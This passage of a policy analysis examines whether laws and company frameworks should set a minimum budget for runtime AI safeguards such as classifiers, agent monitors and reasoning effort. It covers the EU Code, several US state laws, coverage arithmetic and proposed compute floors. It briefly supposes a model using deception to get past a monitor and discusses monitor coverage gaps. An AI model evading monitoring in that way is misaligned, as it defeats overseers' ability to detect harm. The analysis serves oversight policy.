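A weak standard for downstream companies could still backfire. Suppose a provider runs a classifier that adds 1% to a serving cost of $4 per million tokens, and a new law makes app developers responsible for filtering. The provider might switch off its classifier, since its customers now have to run their own. A developer without access to the model's activations would need a separate classifier, which would perhaps add 15%. Filtering would then cost 60 cents per million tokens instead of 4 cents, and the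 product could be less safe if the developer's classifier only just met the standard.

A weak minimum standard can reduce spending only on safeguards that companies would run anyway. If buyers wouldn't pay for a monitor and the provider wouldn't suffer from the harm it prevents, the provider has no commercial reason to run it without a law, so there is no spending for the standard to reduce. The risk of backfiring is therefore a better argument against weak rules for jailbreak filters, which some companies already run, than against rules for monitors that protect outsiders.

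## What laws and company safety frameworks now require

A provider can now break the law by switching off a runtime safeguard. The European Union requires developers of the most capable models to keep serious risks at an acceptable level, and California requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. But neither these laws nor the frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind specify how much computing to use for safety, what share of traffic to check or how long a model should deliberate.

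### The EU requires acceptable risk

The EU's AI Act classes general-purpose models as having "systemic risk" if their capabilities could cause large-scale harm across the EU. Article 55 requires providers of these models to assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) explains that these duties apply to any company that has used at least 10^25 arithmetic operations to train a model deployed in the EU, unless the EU's AI Office grants a waiver.

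The duties took effect on August 2, 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission can now demand information, inspect a model or have it recalled. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives more detail than the Act, which doesn't list the safeguards a provider needs. Companies can sign the Code to show that they comply with the Act, as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have. Meta declined, so it has to show compliance by other means.

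Under the Code, a provider first defines how much risk is acceptable. It then assesses the model and releases it only if the risk, plus a safety margin, stays within that limit. The margin must account for the chance that someone will bypass or disable a safeguard. The Code lists filtering a model's inputs and outputs only as an example of a safeguard, so a provider may choose another. But a provider that relied on a classifier to justify the release needs a new justification before removing it.

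The provider's own limit can therefore imply a minimum coverage, even though the Code doesn't set one. Suppose a provider accepts at most 10 successful attacks per million attempts. Without a classifier, 1,000 would succeed, and with a classifier on all traffic, 5 would (all these figures are invented). If the classifier checks a random share c of the traffic:

successful attacks per million = 5c + 1,000(1 − c)

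The provider has to check at least 99.5% of traffic to stay within its limit. If it had set the limit at 200, it could check as little as 80%. A regulator that wants to protect coverage therefore has to examine how the provider chose the limit.

The Code comes closest to setting a safety budget in its rules on company management. A signatory's board or other management body must oversee the allocation of resources, including "computational resources", to the people responsible for managing risk. The amount must be appropriate for the risks. The Code describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most tests of a model's risks, but it gives no such figure for safeguards that run after release.

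The drafters also recognised that the computing available at inference can affect how well safeguards work. However, their example of a computing change that may require a new risk report is an increase, presumably because a model that reasons for longer can do more dangerous things, and they don't list a cut in deliberation. A provider would still have to update its report if such a cut materially undermined the case that the model was safe, as it might for a model that reads long documents. The Code also lists reasoning that has become harder for people to read as an example of information the AI Office may need, which is relevant to models such as Astra.

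Under the European Commission's Code, the effort a provider must make depends on the size of the risk, not the price of the safeguard. The Code also encourages more efficient methods that are at least as safe. Anthropic could therefore replace an expensive classifier with a cheaper probe that worked as well, but a provider couldn't defend an unacceptable risk by showing that the safeguard was expensive. Cost may still matter indirectly, because a provider under financial pressure has a reason to set a looser limit on acceptable risk.

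### California, New York and Illinois hold companies to their own frameworks

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's compute threshold. The law's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires these developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

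The framework has to describe how the developer tests for dangerous capabilities, applies safeguards and decides whether they are adequate. The law doesn't require particular safeguards. A company that writes that a classifier checks all traffic has to do that, but one that writes only that it applies appropriate safeguards has much more freedom to cut them later. A company that expects strong price competition therefore has a reason to keep its framework vague.

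A developer can also change the promises in its framework, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. The change doesn't need state approval, and the law has no rule on whether the developer can give cost as the reason. In its findings, the legislature calls for care in proportion to the foreseeable risks, but the operative rules don't require a particular level of spending.

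A large developer that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The same maximum applies to misleading statements about the framework, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable. Only the state's attorney general can sue for these penalties.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It is similar to SB 53, but Kodama and Chen note that under it companies must write more detailed frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days. The added detail should make it harder for a company to comply by making only a few general promises. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

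Illinois adds an annual audit by an independent third party. Its governor signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the duties to follow a framework and have an audit begin a year later (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The maximum penalties are the same as New York's.

The audit could make a large difference for monitors, which customers can rarely check. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor must have access to all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents. The developer and the auditor can't have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the result. The auditor reports any material departure from the law's requirements, which include complying with the developer's safety framework. But the law doesn't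 specifically require the auditor to test live traffic, so an auditor that mainly reads policies could miss a monitor that isn't running.

Legislators in California and New York also considered requiring outside evaluation but removed the requirement before their bills became law, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. The Illinois House passed its bill, which includes the audit requirement, by 110 votes to none, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

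### Harms and companies the state laws leave out

California and Illinois define a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

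These definitions fit Anthropic's weapons classifiers and OpenAI's agent monitoring, but not the router that sent sensitive ChatGPT conversations to a reasoning model, because harm to many users in separate conversations isn't a single incident. Removing that router therefore wouldn't have violated SB 53's main duties, even if GPT-5.2 Instant had scored worse on mental health than the models it replaced.

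Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* lists further exceptions that all three state laws share, including one for information already publicly accessible in substantially similar form. A filter that blocks only such information doesn't reduce catastrophic risk as the laws define it.

The state laws also cover only companies that train models, so a small firm that downloads an open model and hosts it without a classifier has no framework to follow. Competition on price is strongest among such hosts, so the state laws don't reach the part of the market where safeguards are most at risk. The EU's Code covers providers of models with systemic risk and asks them to consider the software around a model, but it doesn't require every business that uses the model to run safeguards.

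### Federal policy and the White House accord

The federal government had no comparable law as of June 2026, when the CSIS analysis ends. A June executive order created a voluntary framework for companies to give the government access to models before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, also has agreements to test models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Testing before release can show whether a safeguard works, but not whether the company keeps it running six months later.

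The Trump administration has tried to limit state AI laws. A December 2025 order set up a task force to challenge them in court, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light national framework that would override them. Congress had earlier dropped a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. Illinois lets a developer follow a federal standard instead of the state law, but only if that standard requires equivalent audits.

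On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. NDTV Profit described it as voluntary and legally unenforceable, although Trump called it "morally binding". The reported terms don't set a minimum amount of computing or coverage for safety checks.

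| Rule | Start | Duty that could protect a runtime safeguard | Maximum penalty | Role of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 | Keep systemic risk acceptable | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Can guide the choice between equally safe methods |
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Follow the published framework | $1 million per violation | Not mentioned; the framework could allow it |
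| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Follow a more detailed framework | $1 million, then $3 million | Depends largely on the framework |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027; framework and audit from January 2028 | Follow the framework and have an annual audit | $1 million, then $3 million | Not mentioned; the framework could allow it |
| White House accord | Signed September 2026 | Voluntary internal controls and outside audit | None | Not part of the reported terms |

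### What company frameworks allow when rivals cut safeguards

State laws that enforce a company's own promises are only as strong as those promises. The three leading developers' frameworks all require safeguards for models with dangerous capabilities, but each developer has made some of its commitments conditional on what competitors do.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, updated in April 2025, sorts dangerous capabilities into two levels, "High" and "Critical". Before OpenAI releases a model with High capability, it must have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. At the Critical level, it must also have safeguards during development. An internal group reviews the safeguards and advises the company's leaders, who make the decision. The safeguards can include monitoring, but the framework doesn't specify how much of a model's use must be monitored or how much computing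 power the monitoring must get.

If a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI writes, "we may adjust our requirements". It attaches four conditions:

- OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that the risk landscape has changed.
- It must publicly acknowledge the adjustment.
- It must judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
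- Its safeguards must remain more protective than the rival's.

These conditions would rule out a quiet cut to save money, but they could still allow safeguards to weaken in steps. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 99% of attacks and a rival releases a similar model whose safeguards stop 80%. OpenAI could drop to 85% and still be more protective than the rival. If the rival then fell to 60%, OpenAI could drop again. The condition on overall risk is meant to prevent this, but OpenAI itself judges whether that condition is met, and each reduction may look small beside the risk the rival has already created. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI planned to rewrite its safety rules after the Hugging Face attack, so the clause may change.

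Anthropic went further in its rewrite of the Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to pause if a model reached dangerous capabilities before the required safeguards were ready, but they let it lower the requirements if another developer was moving ahead without equivalent measures. The rewrite dropped the general promise to pause. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer stop development if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

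A promise to pause protects runtime safeguards because the company can't release a model without them. If a safeguard isn't ready or costs too much, the company has to improve it or wait. Without the promise, a company in a close race can decide that waiting is worse than releasing the model without the safeguard. Anthropic has replaced its commitment to pause with published plans for improving safety and regular reports on risk. These can reveal a weak safeguard to outsiders, but they don't stop a release.

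Despite the change in policy, Anthropic delayed training and held back some models in late 2026. But its current leaders chose to do this, and they could decide differently next time.

In December 2025, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet California's SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy. A safeguard that appears only in the voluntary policy may therefore not be enforceable as part of the required framework, though a misleading statement about it could still be illegal.

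Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels" for dangerous abilities such as helping with cyberattacks. A Google governance body must approve a safety case before a model that has reached one of these levels becomes generally available. A safety case is a reasoned argument that the safeguards have reduced the risk enough, and it can include filters against misuse. Google also notes that some measures do society little good unless other developers adopt them, and that whether it adopts them may depend on whether others do. This is less specific than OpenAI's clause because it doesn't commit Google to staying ahead of the least careful rival.

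None of the three frameworks carries a fine of its own. A company that breaks a promise in its framework faces legal trouble mainly through laws such as SB 53, and properly using an exception in the framework doesn't break the promise.

### A provider switches off a monitor on its cheapest tier

Suppose a company with $20 billion in annual revenue sells a coding agent in three tiers. A monitor checks the agent's actions for signs of a cyberattack. On March 1, 2027, the company turns the monitor off for the cheapest tier to save computing power. The company promised the monitor for all customers in its California framework. It has also signed the EU's Code and relied on the monitor to show that the model's risk was acceptable.

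In California, the company breaks the law that day by failing to follow its framework. If its website still says the monitor covers everyone, that statement may be a second violation. The company would probably also be violating New York's law. Illinois won't require companies to follow their frameworks until January 2028.

The company doesn't have to tell California that it has turned off the monitor. It must publish a new transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model, but the monitor is a separate program, so the company could argue that the model hasn't changed. The risk summaries it sends to the state, normally every three months, cover only its internal use of its models.

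Switching off the monitor isn't a reportable safety incident either. The company would have to report an incident within 15 days of discovering it if the model used deception to get around the monitor and this clearly increased catastrophic risk. If the unmonitored agent later causes serious harm, the reporting deadline starts only when the company discovers the incident, and without the monitor it may discover it late or never.

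Employees would be the first to know about a cut to safety spending. California and Illinois protect staff who work on these risks from retaliation if they report a violation, and require large developers to give them a way to report it anonymously inside the company. In California, these anonymous reports must normally reach the company's officers and directors within a quarter. New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections, according to CSIS. Suppose 40 people know about a cut and each has an independent 2% chance of reporting it to the state within a year. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98^40, or 55%. If only five know, it is about 10%.

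The EU's AI Office should learn of the change much sooner. Under the Code, a model with different safeguards counts as a different version, and the provider has to describe the differences in its report to the AI Office. If a deliberate change materially undermines the case for safety, the provider must reassess the risk and update the report before the change reaches customers. It must then send the update to the AI Office within five business days of confirming it, though the public might see only a summary.

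This depends on the company's honesty and on its view of how much the monitor mattered. A company that decided the change was immaterial might not update the report. The Code also requires updates at least every six months, with some exceptions, but only for a provider's most capable models, and the cheapest tier may well run on a smaller model.

The state rules may not cover a small model either. If its training took less than 10^26 operations, it isn't a frontier model under SB 53, and the framework doesn't have to cover it. The promise in this example covers all customers, but a more careful legal department would have limited it to frontier models.

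Illinois would probably provide the first regular outside check. If the monitor was still off in 2028 and the auditor finished its report on December 1 of that year, the company would have to publish a redacted copy by December 31, 22 months after the monitor was switched off. The White House accord might lead to an earlier audit, but a company wouldn't face a legal penalty for ignoring the accord.

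The company could also avoid breaking SB 53 by changing its framework first. It could exempt the cheapest tier on March 1 and publish the new version, with a justification, by March 31. Customers and rivals would then know about the cut, and some customers might leave. But in the EU, the company would still have to show that the risk was acceptable without the monitor.

The penalties may be too small to deter the company. Suppose its cheapest tier processes 100 trillion tokens a year and the monitor costs 10 cents per million tokens. Turning the monitor off would save $10 million a year. State penalties for two violations in California and a first one in New York would total at most $3 million, which is less than the saving even if the company were certain to pay them. However, the California law doesn't define how to count violations, and a court that counted each month separately could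 impose much more.

The maximum EU fine would be $600 million. If the company cared only about money, a 1.7% yearly chance of paying that fine would be enough to make it keep the monitor.

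## Proposals for a minimum safety budget

The simplest way for a legislature to set a minimum safety budget is to require companies to use a fixed share of their computing for safety, but this would favor safeguards that use a lot of computing over ones that work well. Rules on how much traffic a safeguard must cover, or how many attacks it must stop, are more promising, but compliance would be harder to check. The most concrete proposals so far mainly concern computing for research rather than for runtime safeguards.

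### Five ways to write the rule

| Design | What it measures | Who could measure it | How a company could comply without becoming safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of computing | Safeguards' percentage of inference computing | The company, with an auditor checking its logs | Run a wasteful classifier or relabel ordinary computing |
| Coverage floor | Percentage of traffic or agent actions that a safeguard examines | An auditor who compares the safeguard's logs with the product's | Run a weak safeguard on everything |
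| Minimum reasoning effort | Effort level or length of reasoning on risky requests | The provider, with an auditor checking its logs | Pad the reasoning or label few requests as risky |
| Performance standard | How many attacks or harmful actions get through | Independent testers | Prepare for the test or guard testers better than customers |
| Disclosure alone | Whatever the company has to publish | The company, ideally with an auditor | Publish a poor figure and change nothing |

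A coverage floor is easy to understand, but coverage is only half of what matters:

share of harm stopped = coverage × detection rate

A classifier that catches 90% of the attacks it checks, but checks only a random half of the traffic, stops 45% of attacks. One that checks all traffic but catches only 20% of attacks stops fewer, yet only this second classifier would pass a rule requiring 99% coverage. The right level of coverage also depends on the harm. A monitor that checks a random 5% of an agent's actions has a 99% chance of checking at least one bad action if the agent misbehaves in 100 separate actions, but only a 5% chance if the agent does the harm in a single action, such as deleting a database.

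OpenAI's own coverage rule already requires monitoring for certain models whenever they use tools. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, November 18, 2026) says the company now monitors frontier models in "most" internal and external deployment settings, including all internal ones with tools. A legal minimum would have to replace "most" with a percentage and specify what it is a percentage of. Counting actions would be a mistake because an agent can combine ten operations into one command, a problem that counting tokens would avoid.

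A minimum reasoning effort would suit the long documents on which gpt-oss models did so badly at low effort. But the provider would have to identify risky requests before the model had reasoned about them. A rule based on effort levels also wouldn't work for long, since each provider decides how much reasoning counts as "medium" and could reduce it. A minimum number of tokens is harder to evade, but padding could easily meet it. In OpenAI's tests on o1, some of the longest reasoning came from models stuck in unproductive loops, and all of those tokens would count toward the minimum. A simpler rule could forbid a low default effort for agents that read outside documents, but it would do little against an attacker who can choose the setting.

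Performance standards leave the company free to choose its methods, so a cheap safeguard that works would pass. But it is hard to prove that a safeguard works when failures are rare. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one attack in 100,000 succeeds, testers need about 300,000 attempts without a success. Even the 198,000 attempts on Anthropic's finished classifier system weren't enough to show that it was better than the previous generation, so a regulator who wanted proof of improvement would have had to pay for much more testing. Attackers also adapt, so test results may be out of date within months.

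### The case for a floor

The argument for some kind of minimum depends on five premises:

1. Some runtime safeguards prevent serious harm.
2. Competition leads companies to spend less on them than the harm justifies.
3. Existing laws leave room for this underspending.
4. An outsider can measure whatever the rule fixes, and more of it makes products safer.
5. The harm prevented is worth the cost, including the cost to companies that were already careful.

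There is good evidence that classifiers stop many attacks. The evidence for agent monitors is weaker and comes mainly from the companies that run them, but the Hugging Face attack showed what agents can do when monitoring is slow.

The theoretical case that companies underspend on safety is stronger than the direct evidence. Buyers can't see most monitors, and much of the harm falls on people who never bought the product. However, there is no documented case of a company switching off a monitor to save money, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both spent more on safeguards in the past year. Underspending is most plausible among small hosts of open models, which compete on price and attract little attention. A minimum budget would also protect companies that want to be careful, because rivals could no longer undercut them by dropping a safeguard.

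Existing laws do leave room, since they mostly let companies choose their own promises or their own limits on risk.

The argument is weakest on measurement. Auditors can measure computing use quite accurately, but more computing may not mean more safety. They can measure resistance to attack only roughly, though it is much closer to the law's purpose. Coverage falls between the two.

A minimum safety budget can be worthwhile overall and still cover products for which it costs more than the harm it prevents. Suppose a monitor costs 80 cents per million tokens and prevents $5 of harm in a coding agent but only 5 cents in a translation app. If each product processes a million tokens, requiring the monitor in both prevents $5.05 of harm for $1.60. Exempting the translation app would save 80 cents and allow only 5 cents of extra harm.

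Someone could accept the first three premises and still prefer liability to a spending floor. Making companies pay for the harm they cause would also give them a reason to run safeguards, and they could choose the cheapest ones that work. Liability fails mainly when the damage is more than a company could ever pay for. A floor would still bind that company, because it applies before any harm occurs.

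### When the better safeguard fails the test

Suppose a law required companies to spend at least 15% of their total inference computing on safety. That is equivalent to a safety overhead of 17.6% (0.15 / 0.85) relative to all other inference computing. Anthropic's original Constitutional Classifiers would pass, because their 23.7% overhead is 19.2% of the total. Their successor, with an overhead of about 1%, would fail, although there is no sign that it is less secure.

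If serving costs $4 per million tokens, the newer system costs 4 cents per million tokens, and the law would require Anthropic to spend about 71 cents. Anthropic could spend the extra 67 cents by sending all traffic to the stronger classifier instead of only the 5.5% that the probe escalates. This would catch some attacks that the probe misses, but in tests on past attacks the probe caught almost as many as the stronger classifier, which suggests that the gain would be small.

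The 15% rule could do more harm by discouraging research than by wasting computing power. Anthropic's engineers had a reason to look for a more efficient design because the company could sell any computing power they saved. A company at the 15% minimum would gain nothing from such a saving, so it would have no commercial reason to invent the probe. Smaller companies that might have copied the probe would have to keep using the less efficient design.

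Supporters of a floor could reply that the 15% should cover all safeguards together. A company that blocks weapons requests for 1% could spend the other 14% on monitoring agents, where the need is greater and the costs are still high. This is a reasonable answer for a company that sells coding agents, but not for one that sells a simple chatbot, which uses no tools that need monitoring and might be safe at 2%.

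Lawmakers could also lower the percentage as safety measures become more efficient. But the overhead of Anthropic's classifiers fell by more than 90% in about a year, and few legislatures change technical rules that fast. A regulator with the power to set the percentage would be quicker, but it would have to learn about each improvement from companies that want a lower minimum.

A better version would let a company spend less than the 15% if it could show that its safeguards protect people at least as well as a standard system. A company with a good probe, for example, could submit test results, and any company that chose not to test would spend the full 15%. For large companies, this comes close to a performance standard. However, the tests have all the statistical problems described above, so the regulator would have to accept some uncertainty or very few companies would qualify.

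### What counts as safety computing

Relabelling is easiest when the same computing serves two purposes. A reasoning model may use most of its deliberation to work on the user's problem and only two sentences to decide whether to help. In the earlier Astra example, with a 1,000-token prompt, 2,000 tokens of reasoning and a 500-token answer, reasoning takes about 74% of the computing if an output token takes five times as much computing as an input token. Counting all deliberation as safety would let nearly every reasoning model pass a 15% rule without a classifier or monitor, but counting none of it would give a company no credit for making its model reason more about dangerous requests.

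Safety's share of computing can also rise because the rest of the product uses less. Suppose the main model uses 100 units of computing per request and a safety classifier uses 12, or 10.7% of the total. If the company cuts the model's reasoning by 32 units, the classifier's share rises to 15%. That cut would satisfy a 15% minimum, but it could make the model much less safe on long documents.

Accounting rules for AI have so far dealt mainly with the computing used to develop a model. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) discusses laws that apply only above a certain cost or amount of computing. Such thresholds give developers a reason to report low figures. The paper's example is DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose reported direct development cost of under $6 million left out the cost of a stronger model that helped train it.

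Casper and colleagues would let developers exclude work that only reduces risks to society, so that the law doesn't discourage it. Developers would have to justify each exclusion in an itemised report that an auditor can check. A floor on safety spending would need the same kind of report. In both cases the company benefits from calling more of its work "safety", so an auditor should look for work that is wrongly labelled that way. Unlike an exemption, a floor requires companies to spend money, which can lead them to run pointless computing just to have something to report.

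Narrow definitions would make relabelling harder. The law could count only separate classifiers and monitors, and require the company to show what each one does when it finds a problem. A monitor whose alerts nobody reads wouldn't count. But such a rule would favour separate programs over training and deliberation, even when training and deliberation work better.

Companies can also respond to a restriction by moving computing to other models. When OpenAI put Astra under stricter security in August 2026, the chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the following week, and the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. The increase made up for about 85% of the fall, which works out to a drop in total use of only about 2%. OpenAI had a good reason to keep its chips in use, and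 the restriction did what it was meant to do for Astra. But if a safety floor applied only to the most capable models, a company could move customers to a slightly weaker, exempt model and use as much computing as before.

### Small firms and foreign providers

A minimum set as a percentage ignores fixed costs, though it seems fair because it grows with the size of the business. If an annual audit costs $200,000 (an invented figure), a host that processes a trillion tokens a year pays 20 cents per million tokens for it, while one that processes a thousand times as much pays 0.02 cents. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* argues that the 20% overhead of OpenAI's monitoring will reduce profit margins and make it harder for new companies to build leading models. This is a trade publication's prediction about development, but the same reasoning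 applies to serving customers.

A coverage floor can burden a small firm even more than a required share of computing. A separate classifier can add 50% to the cost of serving a small model, and a host legally required to run it on everything would pay that full amount. Exempting small firms would avoid this burden but would also exempt many of the hosts with the strongest reason to drop safeguards.

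Sharing safeguards could solve part of the problem. A probe is little more than a list of weights for a particular model, so the developer of an open model could publish one with it. Hosts would then have a first check that costs almost nothing to run. But attackers could also download the probe and practise against it in private, so hosts would probably still need a second, private classifier, perhaps one that a group of them funds jointly.

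Providers outside the jurisdiction are a problem for all five designs. If a foreign host avoids a 15% safety share and passes the whole saving on to customers, the price response that Demirer and colleagues measured implies about 20% more traffic. Avoiding a 1% safeguard would increase traffic by only about 1%. Cheap safeguards therefore make a national rule much easier to sustain, which is another reason not to set the required spending high.

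A law setting a minimum safety budget can apply to everyone who sells to customers in a country, wherever the servers are. It would cover companies that want contracts with local businesses, but it would not stop someone from downloading an open model or paying an obscure foreign host. The law would therefore protect ordinary users from accidents better than it would stop a determined criminal, who needs only one provider without safeguards.

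### Proposals to move computing from capability research

The most detailed proposals come from a debate about slowing AI development. They would limit the computing power that companies use to build more capable models and move some of it to customers or to safety research. Only parts of these proposals concern runtime safeguards.

*How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, suggests two minimums for how leading US companies use their computing. For example, they would use at least 70% to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. The safety minimum would start at about 5% and rise once the government had seen how well it worked.

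To prevent relabelling, companies would have to publish the results and most of the code from the safety research. A company that used the safety computing for ordinary research would be paying for work it had to share with every competitor. This requirement can't be extended to runtime safeguards, because a monitor's outputs contain customers' private conversations and code. Publishing how the monitor works could also help attackers get around it.

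The two minimums could discourage monitoring, depending on which category it counts towards. Suppose a company uses exactly 70% of its computing to serve customers and wants a monitor that adds a 20% overhead to all of that work. If only generating answers counts towards the 70%, the monitor needs another 14% of the total, but just 5% is left after safety research, so the company would have to drop most of the monitoring. If the monitor counts as part of serving customers, there is room for it, but the company gets no credit for running it.

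In the long run, the AI Futures Project prefers a limit on risk, which is a kind of performance standard. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate each company's risk of causing an existential catastrophe, and the government might cap it at 1% a month. The group expects this to encourage spending on expensive runtime safeguards, including monitoring of AI agents inside the company, because they would lower the estimate. It also warns that assessors may be wrong or give in to pressure from companies, and that a government could use subjective estimates to punish a company it dislikes. Requiring a set share of computing for safety is cruder but harder to abuse in this way.

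*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) explains how outsiders could check such shares. A company would log every job its chips run, including the chip type, the time and who or what started it. It would convert hours on different chips into a common unit and use AI and human reviewers to separate capability research from everything else. It would then publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would verify them.

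Their example of a company that isn't slowing down has this breakdown:

| Use | Share of all computing |
|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Serving customers, with the output later used in training | 2% |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4% |
| Capability research | 64% |
| Other research | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

Safeguard classifiers use 4% of the company's computing and serving customers uses 21%, so the classifiers add an overhead of 19%. They make up 16% of the computing for customers and classifiers together. The company would therefore pass a 15% minimum under either of these measures, but fail if the rule counted safeguards as a share of all its computing.

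Dean and Larsen also describe a scenario in which capability research falls to 20% of computing and customers get 51%. If safeguards kept the same overhead, they would need nearly 10% of all computing instead of 4%. A policy that slows research by moving chips to customers makes runtime safeguards more important because more people and agents use the models.

The proposed logs could be more useful for enforcing a minimum level of coverage than a minimum level of spending. Each monitoring job would record the number of tokens it read and identify the job it was monitoring. An auditor could add up the token counts, compare them with the tokens the company served, and check whether the cheapest tier had less coverage than the others. If a customer doesn't allow the company to keep their data, the logs would contain no transcripts, so the auditor could confirm that a monitor ran but not whether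 it worked.

Accuracy is a bigger concern. Dean and Larsen argue that their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown when companies have strong reasons to cheat. They think extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points of total computing, the error is larger than the entire share used by safeguard classifiers in their example. An audit could then show that capability research had fallen from 64% to 20%, but not whether safeguards had halved.

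Dean and Larsen would also have companies describe about 30 randomly chosen projects from outside capability research, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. If 10% of the computing in this category were mislabelled, the sample would have a 96% chance of including at least one mislabelled project. If 2% were, the chance would be 45%. A mislabelled project in the sample could still go unnoticed, since a company that lies in its totals may also write a misleading description. Dean and Larsen therefore want the figures to appear first in a company's SB 53 framework and later in documents that carry greater liability, such as its financial reports.

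The Institute for Progress proposes a conditional version of the same idea. Once automated AI research passed a specified danger threshold, policy would encourage companies to move resources to safer uses, including inference for customers.

### Who should pay for more safety research?

Every chip that a company assigns to safety has to come from somewhere. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, compares taking it from customers with taking it from capability research. In his model, a company starts with 50% of its computing in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers. The speed of capability research is:

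speed = research productivity × (research share × total computing)^ε

Research productivity rises as models get better at research. In the main scenario, ε is 1/2, so research slows by a smaller percentage than its computing falls. Moving five percentage points of computing from capability research to safety slows progress by about 5%, while taking them from customers instead cuts customers' computing by 11%.

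Customers lose whether the computing for safety comes from their share or from capability research. Taking it from their share reduces service immediately. Taking it from capability research delays better models, as well as the chips that would become free once development was finished. Gan finds that taking it from customers does less harm if those chips can quickly be switched to serving them. In his baseline, this requires customers to end up with more than 63.5% of all computing. Otherwise, capability research should give up some computing as well.

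In the scenario, the chance of a catastrophe is 75% if development proceeds at full speed. Extra safety research lowers it to 51% if the company does more of it early, but customers lose 11.5% of the services they would have received during development. If the starting risk is 25%, the research lowers it to 14%. Gan takes the starting risks from the AI Futures Project's example and describes the results as conditional on that scenario. The results illustrate how the parts of the argument fit together and are not estimates of how dangerous AI is.

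His advice to spend early doesn't apply to runtime safeguards. Early safety research keeps reducing risk for as long as its findings stay relevant, but a monitor reduces risk only from the actions it checks. Doubling monitoring this year makes next year's traffic safer only through what the company learns about building a better monitor. A single minimum for both kinds of spending would therefore encourage companies to treat them as substitutes, and a company could meet it with a large research project and no monitor.

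### What companies disclose about their computing

Anthropic has published some of the figures needed to set a minimum. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) covers how much AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its agents, and how it allocates computing. The company calls computing "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research and development, as quoted in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026).

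From July 13 to 20, about 6% of Anthropic's computing for AI research and development went to safety, including alignment, evaluations and interpretability (the study of how models work inside). For the part of this work that AI led, the figure was about 12%, according to *אנתרופיק מציגה*, a report in the Israeli business daily Globes. Both percentages cover research, with no separate figure for the classifiers and monitors in Anthropic's products, so they don't show whether the company would meet a runtime floor.

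The 6% is close to the share in Dean and Larsen's example, in which other research takes 4 of the 68 points that go to research. It is far below the 25% that the AI Futures Project suggests. The real gap is even larger, because the 25% is a share of all computing and the 6% is a share of research computing only.

Anthropic's figures on agents do concern runtime safeguards, but ones used inside the company. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) reports that more than 30,000 research and engineering agents were running at once on Anthropic's internal platform. The company assesses their oversight by coverage, latency and escalation rate. The monitors blocked over 21,000 of more than a billion decisions, or one in 47,000. A separate system that reviews some of the records afterwards flagged one or two cases per thousand.

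The later review therefore flagged cases at roughly 50 to 90 times the live monitors' blocking rate. This difference may be reasonable, since the review may count problems too minor to justify stopping an agent, and the two systems may not look at the same records. But it shows why a regulator couldn't just set a minimum blocking rate. A low rate could mean that agents behave well or that the monitor misses problems, and a company could raise its rate by blocking harmless actions.

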